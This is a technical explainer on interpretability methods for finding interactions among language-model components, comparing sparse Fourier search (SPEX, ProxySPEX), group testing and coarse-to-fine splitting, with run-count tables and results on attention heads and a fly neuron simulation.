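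For s interactions of up to d components in a model with n components, the computation takes about s·d·n steps, times a logarithmic factor. Methods that list every possible interaction need on the order of nᵈ steps. For 100 interactions of up to three heads in a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 3 million steps compared with 1.1 billion.

These steps don't include running the model. The number of runs is about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂n. For 1,024 heads, that is about 38,000 runs, or 11 hours at one second each. Doubling the number of heads adds only 3,840 runs. But a network with more large interactions needs more bins, and each extra digit in the codes doubles the number of runs. Without sparsity, the method can fail altogether.

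Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on model inputs of up to about 1,000 words. In one example, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. Shapley values attributed most of the failure to the two uses of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing that word with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among four words, the two uses of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero.

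### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It also assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its members. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for film reviews and captioned images, and dropped one member at a time from each coefficient's set. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had one of the largest coefficients.

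Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form. In the chain above, neither head has an effect alone, yet F(a) and F(b) are as large as F(ab) because each head affects the output in the half of the settings where the other is on. This is encouraging for searches over heads, since chains and redundant pairs both have the required hierarchy, although the published test used only words and image patches.

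The method has three main steps:

1. Run the model on random masks in which each component is equally likely to be on or off.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the score from the mask. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests on reviews and captions.

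A tree splits on one component at a time, so it finds a pair most easily when at least one member has an effect of its own. If the score is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on, F(a) and F(b) are both zero, so no first split helps. In simulations with large five-way interactions and no lower-order effects, the trees did poorly.

Another weakness is that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues correct for this in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) by also estimating interactions from the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, though none concerned components inside a network. They recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 components or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of components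 and k is the most components in any interaction being estimated. For triples, nᵏ⁻¹ is 9,216 with 96 heads but only 900 with 30 groups, so the correction is better suited to groups.

### The test on attention heads

Butler and colleagues studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one set at a time. Each set has 96 heads. The history questions came from MMLU, a standard knowledge test. The team used 120 of them to choose which heads to keep and the other 111 to test the choice.

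For each set of layers, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random selections of heads. They zeroed the removed heads and scaled up what remained in each layer to compensate. Each selection took 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor, or about two and a half hours per set of layers.

They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep, and compared the results with LASSO and best-of-N. LASSO is a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and here it gave each head a separate effect with no interactions. Best-of-N tried 5,000 random selections of the required size and kept the most accurate. ProxySPEX beat both in all nine comparisons (three sets of layers, each with 50%, 66% or 83% of heads kept).

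In the table, the shares are parts of the sum of squared coefficients, and the last column gives the range of reported gains.

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 2–11% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 1–6% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1–3% |

The smaller gains are weak evidence because the test set has only 111 questions. Each question is 0.9% of the set, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The gains were also smallest in the last layers, where interactions had the largest share, so a large share doesn't guarantee that modeling interactions will help much with choosing heads.

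The shares are more informative. Layers 30–32 contain 1,488 pairs of heads within a layer and 3,072 across layers. If most interactions are pairwise, the average within-layer pair accounts for about eight times as much of the total as the average across-layer pair.

The scaling step creates some of the measured interaction by itself, because removing one head strengthens the others in its layer. If the heads' effects otherwise added up, these artificial interactions would be roughly 3% of the single-head share. That could explain part of the 8% in the first layers but very little of the 39% in the last. The experiment varied only three neighboring layers at a time, so it also can't detect interactions between distant layers.

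### The two approaches on one budget

This table compares how many runs each approach needs. The ProxySPEX row uses 8·n·log₂n, the largest number of masks in the main tests on inputs.

| Method | 96 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of heads | 4,657 | 524,801 |
| Every pair and triple of heads | 147,537 | 178,957,825 |
| SPEX, with 256 bins | about 25,000 | about 38,000 |
| ProxySPEX | about 5,000 | about 82,000 |
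| Every pair of 30 groups | 466 | 466 |
| Every pair and triple of 30 groups | 4,526 | 4,526 |

SPEX looks better than ProxySPEX for 1,024 heads only because the SPEX row assumes that 256 bins are still enough, while the ProxySPEX rule allows for more interactions in a larger network.

For 96 heads, 5,000 runs are enough to measure every pair directly while all the other heads stay on. Sparse search has a clear advantage only for larger sets of components or for interactions among three or more components, though it does use every run to estimate each coefficient, while a direct test of a pair uses four.

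Running sparse search over all 1,024 heads also has the same problem as a partition explainer. A typical mask would turn off half of the heads and badly damage the model, so sparse search seems best suited to a few neighboring layers or the components of one circuit.

Which approach finds more also depends on where the interactions are. This table assumes that each group contains about 34 heads.

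| Interactions in the network | Testing pairs of groups | Sparse search |
|---|---|---|
| One strong pair in different groups | Finds the two groups | Finds the two heads |
| One strong pair in the same group | Misses it | Finds the two heads |
| Two strong pairs with opposite signs, between the same two groups | Measures a total near zero | Finds both pairs |
| 1,156 pairs of 0.001 each, between the same two groups | Measures a total of about 1.2 | Probably misses them all |

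The last row is the best case for grouping, because many small effects can add up to a large one that no short list of interactions would show. The two middle rows favor single components. Circuit discovery has a related problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that coarse tests treat many different sets of connections as one circuit, which hides redundancy that tests of individual connections reveal.

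Results for groups are usually easier to read than results for single components. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) praises SPEX for working with any model but notes that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. A list of 200 interactions between numbered heads would be even harder to interpret.

### Redundancy among many components

Random masks are good at detecting heads that have a single backup. Removing one of two redundant heads from the intact model changes nothing, but in half of all random masks the other head is already off, so removing the first has an effect. In the first table of this section, each redundant head therefore has a coefficient as large as an independent head's.

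This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of redundant heads grows. If any one of r heads is enough for the task, a mask must turn off all r to show that they matter.

| Redundant heads | Masks with all of them off | Nonzero coefficients, besides F(∅) | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31 | 1/32 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 2,047 | 1/2,048 |

GPT-2 small has eleven name mover heads and backups. If they were fully interchangeable, only masks that turned off all eleven would show their effect. A set of 5,000 random masks would include only two or three of these, so a sparse search would probably identify none of the heads as important. Keeping fewer heads on would make such masks more common, but it would also damage the rest of the model.

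Ablating one group that contains all eleven heads would reveal the loss, but if the heads are in eleven different groups, ablating two or three groups at a time won't reveal it. Widespread redundancy is therefore a reason to first group components by downstream similarity.

### Coarse groups first, then smaller ones

A researcher can also combine the approaches by testing large groups and then splitting only those that interact. With 1,024 heads in 32 groups of 32, testing every pair of groups takes 529 runs. If one pair of groups interacts, splitting both in half gives four smaller pairs, which take eight more runs to test. Five rounds of halving identify the two heads responsible, bringing the total to 569 runs. At one second per run, this search takes under ten minutes, while testing every pair of heads would take six days. Unlike SPEX, which fixes all its masks in advance, it uses early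 results to decide what to test next.

The weakness is that opposite interactions can cancel before the search reaches them. Suppose the researcher splits groups only if their interaction is at least 0.5 in size:

| Groups | Interactions between their heads | Measured total | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and H | +3.0 and −2.8 | +0.2 | No |
| G and K | +0.6 | +0.6 | Yes |

The search would report the interaction of 0.6 and miss two that are about five times as large. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch this case, but not a case where the two interactions cancel exactly.

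A better safeguard is to split some of the groups that don't appear to interact. If the two hidden interactions involve four different heads, randomly halving both groups separates the interactions about three times out of four. Doing this for every pair of groups takes 2,048 more runs, or 34 minutes, a small fraction of the time needed to test every pair of heads.

### Coarse-to-fine searches in practice

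Recent methods use several scales to decide which components belong in a circuit. No published method seems to measure interactions between groups of heads and then split the groups that interact.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) clusters an attribution graph into supernodes at several levels and searches from the coarsest level down. Its worst-case running time is on the order of n²·log n, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every subset, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the right circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead learns which components to keep at every level at once, from whole attention heads and MLPs down to neurons. This could avoid discarding a useful neuron because the larger unit containing it looked unimportant at an earlier stage.

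The most detailed comparison comes from *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), which searched a simulation of 4,604 neurons from a fly's nervous system for a small set that could still produce the walking rhythm. The search always kept 145 input and motor neurons. An earlier study had found that three more were enough, for a total of 148.

One search removed neurons in bundles, from large to small, and still had 221 neurons left after 400 runs. The other search tried to remove a large set and, if that failed, split the set and tested the parts. It got down to 148 neurons within 97 runs from five of seven random starts, although only three of those five found the published set. The remaining two starts stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons, so such a search is worth repeating several times.

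Two of the three essential neurons had an interaction of +0.89 (in the sign convention used here), close to what a chain would give, while 24 random pairs from the rest of the network had interactions of exactly zero. There are nearly 10 million possible pairs, so testing them at random would almost never find the important one. Random masks might do much better, since one in eight would keep all three essential neurons on. Mahdavi and colleagues did not try SPEX or ProxySPEX.

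In their smaller simulations, redundancy complicated splitting. After finding parts that could each be removed safely, the search checked whether it could remove them all together. This check never failed when effects simply added up, but it failed 73% of the time in networks with a redundant pair. When it failed, the search had to remove the parts one by one.

Splitting is also not always better than removing bundles. A faster version of the splitting search did worse on a model of the complete nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest splitting when a few essential neurons are hidden among many irrelevant ones, and removing bundles when the task depends on many neurons working together. A researcher who doesn't know which situation applies to a language model could try both on a few hundred runs before choosing one for the remaining runs.
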